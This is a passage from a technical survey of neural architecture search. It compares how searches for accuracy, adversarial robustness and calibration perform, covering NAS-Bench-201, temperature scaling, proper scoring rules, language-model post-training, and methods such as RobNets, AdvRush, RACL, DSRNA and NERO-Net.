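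The training method also affects robustness much more than the choice among good designs does. Averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks at ε = 3 and ε = 8, the most robust design reaches about 30% accuracy after standard training and about 60% after adversarial training. For the designs that local search finds, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points. Some of that loss may come from shorter training rather than the altered images, because the adversarial runs lasted 50 epochs and the standard ones 200.

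The effects of training and architecture are harder to separate for networks outside a dataset like NAS-Bench-201. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with counterparts that had standard training. It found counterparts for 184 of 186 models, but only 90 had the same architecture, and the other 94 had a similar one. In NAS-Bench-201, all 6,466 designs have an exact counterpart.

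### What a correlation of 0.985 can hide

A rank correlation this high seems to leave no room for disagreement, but it can coexist with a complete lack of agreement among the best designs. Suppose two rankings are identical except that someone has shuffled the top quarter of one of them at random. On average, their rank correlation is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3\approx 0.984$$

Shuffling only the top tenth of a ranking would still leave a rank correlation of 0.999 with the original. Most of the correlation comes from the many pairs of designs that are far apart in the ranking, such as a good one and a poor one. A search that works never has to choose between such designs at the end.

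The actual rankings are not shuffled like this, but Wu and colleagues' plot does show more disagreement near the top than near the bottom. The five designs that they tested with Square Attack show why the poor designs are so easy to rank:

| Edges removed by the zero operation | Clean (%) | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46 | 48.26 |
| 1 | 79.28 | 47.98 |
| 2 | 78.42 | 47.11 |
| 3 | 74.56 | 44.42 |
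| 4 | 53.20 | 31.91 |

Going from three removed edges to four lowers accuracy by 21 points on clean images and 13 points under PGD attack, so those designs will rank in the same order on almost any measure. Removing just one edge lowers either accuracy by less than 0.3 points. When differences are this small, two good designs can easily rank differently on clean images and under attack.

For someone running a search, how many points the chosen design scores below the best one matters more than how many places it ranks below it. After adversarial training, the top designs score so closely that picking the wrong one makes almost no difference, whereas after standard training it lowers the score by several points. The search experiments are more informative than the correlation coefficients because they show this difference.

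Even after adversarial training, a search on clean accuracy may well select against robustness to reduced contrast. Wu and colleagues tested their networks on the 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The rank correlation with PGD accuracy at ε = 8 was above 0.9 for 14 of them, but −0.574 for images with reduced contrast.

That figure also constrains the relationship with clean accuracy. If A and B have a correlation of 0.985, and B and C have a correlation of −0.574, then the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

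$$0.985\times(-0.574)\pm\sqrt{(1-0.985^2)(1-0.574^2)}$$

which runs from about −0.71 to −0.42. So designs that are more accurate on clean images tend to be worse on low-contrast ones. If the pattern holds among the best designs, a search on clean accuracy would do worse on these images than a random pick, and so would a search on PGD accuracy. The practical harm may be small, since the networks generally cope badly with contrast changes this severe, and the ranking may only separate poor networks from slightly worse ones.

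### Larger images and transformers

All of these results come from very small images, 32×32 pixels in CIFAR and 16×16 in ImageNet-16-120. Designs that are robust on one of the three datasets tend to be robust on the others, but this is only weak evidence about photographs of ordinary size. Because all the networks share a skeleton, differences in overall depth or width can't explain why some are more robust than others. For the same reason, the results can't show whether such differences explain the gap between searched and hand-designed networks. The space also has no attention layers, so it contains no transformers.

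The closest equivalent for transformers is a dataset from *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The researchers sampled 1,000 designs from each of three search spaces, for small, medium and large models, and tested them on ImageNet and on eight collections of unusual images, such as sketches, corrupted photographs and computer-generated scenes.

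In the middle space, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs varied by only 2.25 points from the worst design to the best. Accuracy on the unusual images varied by 4.86 points on average, and by 9.65 on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images with odd backgrounds, textures and materials. Designs with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore differ considerably on images unlike their training images.

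The team also divided the designs in this space into 30 groups by size and took the most accurate in each. These were generally not the best on the unusual images, and the rank correlations between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on unusual ones were mostly low. This is evidence that selecting for ordinary accuracy neglects robustness rather than selecting against it. The correlations are low partly because the designs' ordinary accuracies fall within a narrow range, as they do among the top designs in NAS-Bench-201.

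Simple measures of model size, such as parameter count, predicted accuracy better than any of the seven more elaborate training-free scores that Ho and colleagues tried. The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy averaged 0.46 for ordinary images and 0.36 for unusual ones, but it was −0.08 for ImageNet-D. A search that uses parameter count as its proxy score would therefore not help find models that are accurate on ImageNet-D.

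Networks with a larger embedding dimension, the number of values used to represent each patch, did tend to do better on most of the unusual images. The team checked this by training several versions of a hand-designed transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other non-photographic renditions, from 41.58% to 48.28%. Adding four layers instead lowered accuracy to 37.80%, even though that version had more weights.

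The 3,000 designs are only a sample of the search space, and Ho and colleagues didn't train them separately. Each design took its weights from one of three large networks that contain all the designs in their space, so a design's accuracy may differ from what it would reach if trained separately. The dataset also has no adversarial attacks or adversarially trained networks. It supports the finding that accuracy is an incomplete guide to robustness under ordinary training, but it can't show whether adversarial training would bring the accuracy and robustness rankings closer together for transformers, as it does in NAS-Bench-201.

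## Calibration measured across a whole search space

The first large studies of calibration disagreed about whether more accurate networks are worse calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. LeNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85%, or 0.0485 as a decimal, and ResNet's was 16.53%. When the team made a ResNet deeper or wider, its error rate fell and its ECE rose.

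The usual training loss, log loss, may make large networks overconfident. For each image, it is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident, and some of that confidence is misplaced on new images. Late in the training of one ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse.

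Four years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that this was not a general trend. If it were, a search on accuracy would tend to select against calibration. The newest families, including vision transformers, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated, though within most families larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. Using 300 times as many images for pretraining (a first round of training on a large general collection) had no consistent effect on calibration, so the researchers suspect that architecture is a major influence.

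Both teams studied hand-designed networks, so neither result shows what a search would do.

### Accuracy and calibration in 39,234 designs

In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues measured calibration across whole search spaces, covering the 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201 and the 32,768 designs in NATS-Bench that differ only in layer width. Each of these 39,234 designs had been trained on three datasets, giving 117,702 networks. The team took up to 102 measurements of each network. Ninety of these are binned calibration errors, computed with each of five formulas at nine bin counts, before and after temperature scaling. The rest include log loss and calibration measures that need no bins.

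Among the CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones had lower ECE, but there was no clear pattern across all 6,466 cells. Broken cells, whose ECE can be close to zero, probably explain part of the difference. Among working designs, searching for accuracy should therefore improve calibration slightly compared with picking at random. In contrast, for networks with standard training, accuracy conflicted with robustness to attacks among the best designs.

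Calibration rankings do not carry over from one dataset to another. A design's ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with its ECE on CIFAR-100 and none with its ECE on ImageNet-16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-16-120 was negative. The correlation between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 was stronger. Results for 11 vision transformers were similar. Someone who searches for a well-calibrated design on CIFAR-10 therefore has little reason to expect it to be well calibrated on other datasets.

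The effect of network width on ECE depends on the dataset. Tao and colleagues compared networks with 8, 16 and so on up to 64 filters in every layer. The effect was modest on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-16-120 ECE rose from about 3% to 8%. This is the best evidence in the dataset that a search for accuracy could favor poorly calibrated networks. Wider networks are usually more accurate, so a search over widths on ImageNet-16-120 would probably choose a wide one, with a higher ECE than a random pick. Guo and colleagues' finding that larger networks are overconfident seems to hold on harder datasets but not on CIFAR-10, where the largest networks were better calibrated than medium-sized ones.

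### Temperature scaling

A high ECE is often easy to fix after training. A classifier gives each class k a raw output z_k, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw output by the same number T first, so the confidence becomes

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 makes the network less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. People choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on images held out from training.

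Suppose a network always gives its first, second and third choices raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. On 100 held-out images, the first choice is right 67 times, the second 24 times and the third 9 times, so the network is overconfident and its ECE is about 20%. Setting T = 2 halves the raw outputs to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the ECE falls below 1%.

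Guo and colleagues got similarly large improvements from real networks on CIFAR-100:

| Network | ECE before scaling (%) | ECE after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 10.37 | 1.18 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 15.00 | 2.32 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |

A search for the lowest raw ECE would choose LeNet, which is less accurate than ResNet and, after scaling, also worse calibrated.

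Tao and colleagues found that this kind of reordering is normal. Across all the cells of NAS-Bench-201, the Kendall rank correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling was close to zero on CIFAR-10, so knowing which of two designs has the lower raw ECE barely helps predict which will have the lower ECE after scaling. Results were similar on the other two datasets and among the 1,000 most accurate designs. Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so most people who care about calibration can use it, and for them a search on raw ECE ranks designs by a value that scaling will change.

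Measurement noise may explain some of that near-zero correlation. ECE is small after scaling and then depends heavily on the number of bins. Values measured with 500 bins barely correlated with values measured with 100. Minderer and colleagues found that for one family of scaled networks, changing the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE. Noise doesn't make raw ECE a better objective, though, because a search has little to gain from the differences that remain after scaling if they are too small to measure reliably.

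Architecture can still affect calibration after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues found that the newest families stayed better calibrated than older ones. They also fitted T on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the networks on corrupted ones. ECE generally rose with the severity of the corruption, but more slowly for vision transformers than for most other families, and larger networks tended to stay better calibrated than smaller ones. A search that scored calibration on unfamiliar images might therefore find differences that temperature scaling does not remove.

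Temperature scaling also needs held-out data and a separate fitting step. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) avoids both by training the network and its correction together. It treats this as a two-level problem, as DARTS does for weights and architecture, and uses log loss to improve accuracy and calibration at once.

### Proper scoring rules

Log loss can do both because it is a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. If q is the true distribution over the classes and ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss from stating p, then a proper scoring rule satisfies

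$$\ell(q,q)\le\ell(p,q)\quad\text{for every }p$$

The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong).

Here are three hypothetical models for a task with two equally common classes. Each model is equally accurate on both classes and assigns the same confidence to all its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss after scaling |
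|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 80% | 99% | 0.80 | 19% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 9% | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.325 |

A and B score the same on accuracy and AUC, but A scores much better on log loss because B makes 20 mistakes per hundred answers and each adds −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to its total loss. A search that ranks designs by log loss on validation data therefore rewards calibration, even if calibration isn't a listed objective.

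But log loss also prefers C to A, even though C is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain this by splitting the loss of a model f into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(f)=\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error},\qquad \text{refinement error}=\min_g\,\text{loss}(g\circ f)$$

Here g is any rule for relabelling the model's probabilities, so the refinement error is the loss that remains after the best correction. B's loss of 0.929 consists of 0.429 from calibration and 0.500 from refinement, while C's consists of 0.145 and 0.325. It makes sense to prefer C because it distinguishes the classes better and scaling can remove its overconfidence.

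ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Model A has a perfect ECE even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A search that optimizes only ECE could select a model like that, or a broken one.

Berta and colleagues recommend selecting models by their validation log loss after temperature scaling. They tested this on tabular data with decision trees and two kinds of neural network. For each dataset they ran a small AutoML search, trying 30 random settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. They also used this score to decide when to stop training. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, selecting by log loss after scaling usually gave a lower test log loss than selecting by ordinary log loss. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling. An accuracy search can therefore choose a model whose probabilities contain less information,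 and temperature scaling doesn't repair this.

DARTS adjusts its design to reduce validation log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes on images outside the training set. After the search it discards the weights and keeps only the design, so any benefit to calibration must come from the design. The poor agreement between datasets suggests that such benefits may not last when the data changes.

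### Searches that score calibration or uncertainty

Tao and colleagues also ran searches on NAS-Bench-201 with a score that combines accuracy and ECE:

$$\mathrm{HCS}_\beta=(1+\beta)\,\frac{\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{ECE})}{\beta\,\mathrm{Acc}+(1-\mathrm{ECE})}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean. With β = 3, a point of ECE counts about three times as much as a point of accuracy. The table compares CIFAR-10 searches that use this setting with ones that optimize only accuracy.

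| Method | Score used | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | accuracy | 94.01 | 4.25 |
| Local search | combined, β = 3 | 93.57 | 3.91 |
| Evolution | accuracy | 93.91 | 4.20 |
| Evolution | combined, β = 3 | 93.62 | 3.90 |
| Random search | accuracy | 93.52 | 4.15 |
| Random search | combined, β = 3 | 93.55 | 4.23 |

Searches that optimized only accuracy found models with ECE about 0.3 points higher than searches that optimized the combined score, but the combined score lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Random search did not benefit from the combined score. Temperature scaling reduces ECE far more. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.60% to 0.83% with no loss of accuracy.

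Searching for an ensemble of networks instead of a single network has given larger improvements. The networks in an ensemble usually have the same architecture, but *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) describes searches for ensembles with varied architectures in the DARTS and NAS-Bench-201 spaces. On CIFAR-10, these had up to 40% lower ECE than the comparison ensembles. They also tended to be better calibrated on shifted data, where a temperature fitted on ordinary images is less dependable. *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search* (2023) continues this approach, on the reasoning that combining architectures prevents overconfidence in any one of them. *NADS* (2020) describes a search for a distribution of architectures, intended to improve how models estimate their own uncertainty.

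Luo and Deshwal (2025), in *COM-BOM*, searched for the best set of worked examples to put before a question in a language model's prompt. Their pool of 32 examples allows about 4.3 billion different sets. For each set they tried, they had the model answer every validation question several times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the answers as the confidence. Their program optimized accuracy and ECE together and built up a Pareto front.

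With Qwen3-8B, the search raised average accuracy over 13 subjects to 45.3%, from 43.5% when the model was given no examples, and lowered ECE from 31.7% to 25.2%. Random search gave 43.4% accuracy and 29.9% ECE. In a separate test on health questions, searching on accuracy alone gave worse trade-offs between accuracy and calibration than searching on ECE alone. An ECE of 25% is still very poor, so choosing better examples only slightly reduces this model's overconfidence.

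### What post-training does to language models

Most evidence about calibration in language models concerns their training rather than their design, because nobody has trained thousands of large designs for comparison. This evidence is still useful here because training stages differ in whether their objective is a proper scoring rule. A base model learns to predict the next piece of text by minimizing log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct.

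In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

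The researchers explain the base models' calibration by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence would lower its log loss. If a model is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower the loss, and they argue that training on log loss should produce such an easy improvement. A small image classifier that goes through the same training set hundreds of times may not end up calibrated, because it can lower its training loss by becoming overconfident. Large language models process most of their pretraining text only once, and Berta and colleagues give this as a reason why these models are better calibrated.

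Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps separate the effects of the training objectives. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also been trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports a related effect of post-training in Llama 2, where the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased than the base version's did.

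A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores confidence, just as accuracy does in architecture search. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the alternative by having a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracting a Brier score from the reward:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

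where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other datasets as well.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE (%) | Other datasets, accuracy (%) | Other datasets, ECE (%) |
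|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

The right/wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The 63% accuracy and 37% ECE add up to 100%, as they would for a model that claimed to be certain of every answer. The same is true on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE became worse than the base model's. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated ECE on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

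As with image classifiers, a correction after training achieved much of the same improvement. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's answers were right, which lowered ECE to 7% on HotpotQA and 24% elsewhere. This takes much more computation than temperature scaling because two large models have to run.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when agreement among its sampled answers matches how often they are right. In *SanSi* (2026), a reward based on the Brier score gave a lower ECE than ordinary supervised training in all three repeats (9.3%, 7.1% and 6.4%, compared with 9.9%, 10.0% and 7.9%). Accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 0.3 points higher than with supervised training. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a 14-billion-parameter forecasting model,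 trained with a proper scoring rule, that matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. They recommend comparing such training with a separate calibrator, using the same data, model and computing budget.

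## Searches that reward robustness

When a search's objective changes from accuracy to robustness and the search space and training stay the same, the gain in robust accuracy measures how much the accuracy search misses. In NAS-Bench-201, that gain was about 7 points under PGD after standard training and 0.3 points after adversarial training. The searches below use much larger spaces, mostly similar to the DARTS space, and nobody can look up the best design in them. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for CIFAR-10 with attacks at ε = 8.

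### RobNets: sampling from one large network

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues wanted to measure the robustness of many adversarially trained designs without training each from scratch. They built a supernet, one large network that contains every design in the search space, with weights shared among the designs. A cell has 14 possible edges. Each edge can carry a separable convolution (a kind that needs less computation), a skip connection, both or neither, so there are 4^14, or about 270 million, possible cells.

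For each batch of training images, the program picks a random design a from the supernet, attacks it with 7-step PGD, and trains the shared weights w on the altered images:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(w,a,x',y)\right]$$

The team then sampled 1,000 designs, gave each three more epochs of adversarial training, and ranked them by accuracy under PGD.

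Guo and colleagues compared the 300 most robust designs with the 300 least robust. A linear classifier given only the operations in each cell correctly classified 98.7% of them. Nearly all its weights were positive, so an extra operation almost anywhere was associated with higher robustness. They conclude that dense connections improve robustness. Network size may explain part of this, because denser cells tend to have more convolutions, and robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions.

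They also searched a larger space in which every cell of a network can be different. To save time, they first discarded designs whose internal features changed a lot under attack. For cell l, they computed

$$G_l(x)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w}F^{in}_{s,t}(x)\,F^{out}_{s,t}(x),\qquad D_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\|G_l(x)-G_l(x')\|^2$$

where F^in and F^out are the features entering and leaving the cell at each position of an h × w grid, x′ is the attacked version of x, and N is the number of images. G records which input and output features are active together, and D is how much the attack changes that pattern. In a sample of 50 designs, a larger D in the deeper cells went with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

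The resulting network, RobNet-free, has 5.5 million weights. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 82.8% on clean images and 52.6% under a 100-step PGD attack. DenseNet-121, a hand-designed network with 7.0 million weights, had 82.7% and 47.5%. The 1,000 random designs averaged 50.3% in the team's quicker test, so the search space may account for much of RobNet-free's 5-point lead under attack.

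### AdvRush: penalizing curvature

AdvRush adds a penalty to the DARTS objective for designs whose loss curves sharply around the input image:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)+\gamma\,\bigl\|\ell(x+hz^*)-\ell(x)\bigr\|$$

Here ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and z* is a step of length 1 in the FGSM direction. The factor h = 1.5 scales that step, and γ = 0.01 weights the penalty. If the loss has no curvature in that direction, the gradient is the same before and after the step, and the penalty is zero. The program runs an ordinary DARTS search for 50 epochs and applies the penalty only in the last ten.

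Mok and colleagues also tried a more obvious objective, adjusting the design to lower the loss on attacked images. They ran six such searches, three with FGSM and three with PGD. After adversarial training, the chosen designs had between 46.2% and 48.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary DARTS, which ignores robustness, and 53.1% for AdvRush. The researchers suspect that alternating between fitting clean and attacked images disrupts the search. The six designs were also smaller than AdvRush's, with 2.1 to 3.0 million weights compared with 4.2 million.

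### RACL: limiting how much a change can grow

In *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) constrain the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change to its input. A network with a small constant is hard to attack because small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. According to *LiST* (2026), a paper on a training method that scales this constant, computing it exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use the product of the layers' constants as an upper bound.

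The search, called RACL, expresses that bound in terms of the design:

$$\lambda\le C\prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta^{(i,j)}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\lambda_o$$

The products run over the cells k and the nodes j in each cell. α is the share of each operation on an edge, β is the weight of each edge, and C covers the parts of the network that the search can't change. Each operation o has a constant λ_o, which is 0 for the zero operation and 1 for a skip or max pooling. For a convolution, it depends on the learned weights. An edge that is half skip and half a convolution with a constant of 3 has a bound of 2.

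The program draws α and β from probability distributions and adjusts the distributions. It minimizes the loss while requiring the bound to stay below a target λ* with probability η, set at 90%:

$$\Pr[\lambda\le\lambda^*]\ge\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\ln\lambda^*-\mu\ge\Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the bound. In practice, Dong and colleagues replace σ with σ² to make the problem easier to solve. When σ is below 1, the replacement weakens the constraint, so the probability can fall below 90%.

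After adversarial training, RACL's network had 83.9% clean accuracy and 49.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.7% and 47.9% for DenseNet-121. With standard training, 10-step PGD reduced their accuracy to 1.9% and 0.1%, respectively. The choice of architecture therefore added less than 2 points of accuracy under attack, while adversarial training added more than 45. The difference in attack steps between the two tests is unlikely to change this conclusion.

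### The same training for every network

The hand-designed results in the RACL paper are identical to those that Guo and colleagues had published, so the two sides of that comparison probably had different training. Mok and colleagues retrained networks from all three searches with one recipe:

| Network | Chosen for | Weights (millions) | Clean, standard training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | AutoAttack, adversarial training (%) |
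|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | by people | 11.2 | 95.84 | 84.09 | 43.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | by people | 7.0 | 95.97 | 85.95 | 47.46 |
| DARTS | accuracy | 3.3 | 97.46 | 85.17 | 46.79 |
| P-DARTS | accuracy | 3.4 | 97.49 | 85.37 | 48.52 |
| RACL | robustness | 3.6 | 96.76 | 84.63 | 47.64 |
| RobNet-free | robustness | 5.6 | 96.40 | 85.00 | 48.56 |
| AdvRush | robustness | 4.2 | 97.58 | 87.30 | 50.05 |

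Adversarial training provides nearly all the robustness here. Mok and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD attack falls close to zero for networks with standard training, while all seven adversarially trained networks reach at least 45% under 20-step PGD.

The architecture adds a few points of robustness at most, except on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. AdvRush beats DenseNet-121 by 2.6 points under AutoAttack, but P-DARTS, which came from a search on accuracy alone, already beats DenseNet-121 by 1.1. On SVHN, AdvRush is 14.6 points ahead of DenseNet-121 under 20-step PGD but only 1.6 ahead of P-DARTS, so the accuracy-only search accounts for a larger share of the gain. On CIFAR-100, AdvRush is 1.5 points more robust than DenseNet-121 and 3.6 points less accurate on clean images.

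The other two robust searches lose most of their original lead. RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 under 100-step PGD falls from 5.1 points to 1.2, so about four points of it depended on the training recipe. RACL's lead over DARTS under 20-step PGD falls from 4.4 points in its own paper to 0.2 here. Under AutoAttack, RACL is level with DenseNet-121 but has slightly lower clean accuracy.

Comparing figures from separate papers can reverse the ranking of two methods. The survey by Gambella and colleagues lists 55.3% for RACL and 52.8% for AdvRush under 100-step PGD. When both were trained the same way, AdvRush again had 52.8%, but RACL had 50.5%.

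### DSRNA: bounding what an attack can do

Hosseini, Yang and Xie, in *DSRNA*, also start from DARTS, but their objective includes an explicit robustness score R:

$$\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha,x_i)-\gamma R(w^*(\alpha),\alpha,x_i)\Bigr]$$

In one version, R is a certified bound, meaning that attacks smaller than R provably cannot change the network's answer. The program finds linear upper and lower bounds on each operation's output, multiplies them by the operation's share in the design, and propagates them through the network. This takes about four GPU-days.

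The other version takes a tenth of the time. It uses the Jacobian, the table of gradients that shows how each of the network's K outputs responds to each colour value:

$$R=-\frac{\delta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|J_k(x)\|_q$$

J_k is the gradient of output k, and δ is the size of the attack. For attacks that limit the change to each colour value, q = 1, which means adding up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the sum is 20 and each colour value can change by 0.01, the output can move by about 0.2 at most.

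The reported accuracies are high, at 97.4% clean and 59.2% under AutoAttack for the certified version, and 97.5% and 59.1% for the Jacobian version. The comparison includes no adversarially trained hand-designed network. The DSRNA networks were trained with a penalty on large Jacobians, while the RobNets had adversarial training, so the lead over RobNet-free reflects both architecture and training. The fairest comparison is with PC-DARTS-ADV, another searched network, which had the same training as DSRNA. It reached 55.3% under AutoAttack, so about 4 points can be attributed to the DSRNA objective.

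There are two reasons to doubt the absolute figures. The highest clean accuracy among the 98 published robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* is 95.2%, and DSRNA's network would beat that with only 3.5 million weights. Hosseini and colleagues also say their FGSM attack used ε = 2, but their FGSM figures for the RobNets match those that Guo and colleagues measured at ε = 8.

The certificates cover only tiny attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average certified attack size was 0.0049 for DSRNA and 0.0040 for PC-DARTS-ADV. The usual attack size of 8/255, or 0.031, is about six times the DSRNA figure, so the certificates don't guarantee the accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

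### NERO-Net and other recent searches

NERO-Net (2026) drops the DARTS search space and uses evolution to build whole networks. Valentim and colleagues gave every candidate standard training and scored it by

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under FGSM. With β = 4, clean accuracy counts 16 times as much as robustness. They chose FGSM because a stronger attack would push every candidate close to zero and leave nothing to rank.

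Early versions of the search fell into what the researchers call a robustness trap. A network that assigns almost every image to the same class gets few images right, but an attack rarely changes its output, so A is high. The program now rejects any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class. It also scores networks on clean accuracy alone until the population averages 80%.

Five runs tried 2,000 candidates in total, training each candidate for at most 30 minutes. The search began from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier search that did not optimize for robustness. The researchers then trained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each with standard training and ten times each with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack in this table covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

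| Training | Test | NSGA-Net (%) | NERO-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 95.55 | 93.47 |
| Standard | FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 |
| Standard | 20-step PGD | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | clean | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.13 | 40.40 |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, L2 limit | 60.79 | 70.98 |

The search improved accuracy under FGSM, the measure it optimized, but almost none of that improvement remained under PGD. After adversarial training, NERO-Net had 34.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on all test images, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net, which has 26.7 million weights to NSGA-Net's 3.4 million, needed a different training recipe, but they have not fully tested this.

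NERO-Net did perform best under attacks with an L2 limit, which restricts the overall size of the change to an image rather than the change to each colour value. The search did not aim for this benefit. The study did not include an adversarially trained hand-designed network for comparison.

In *HERCULES*, Gambella and colleagues define the general problem as optimizing clean accuracy and robustness together, with a minimum for each. Besides AdvRush, RACL and RobNets, they describe three searches for adversarial robustness. RNAS rewards designs that give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. Its network had 86.3% clean accuracy and 52.7% under 20-step PGD, close to AdvRush's 53.1%. WsrNAS optimizes for a range of attack sizes, and REASON uses CLEVER, a score that does not depend on any particular attack. On ImageNet, REASON's network had 78.9% clean accuracy, 43.1% under FGSM and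 18.3% under 100-step PGD.

The survey reports results for all six searches only under FGSM and PGD, attacks that can make a network look more robust than it would under AutoAttack. It also reports that WideResNet-28-10, a widened ResNet with three times as many weights as ResNet-18, gains 5% in robust accuracy over ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 points under 100-step PGD, though clean accuracy rises by 8 points.

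### Where robustness scores stop working

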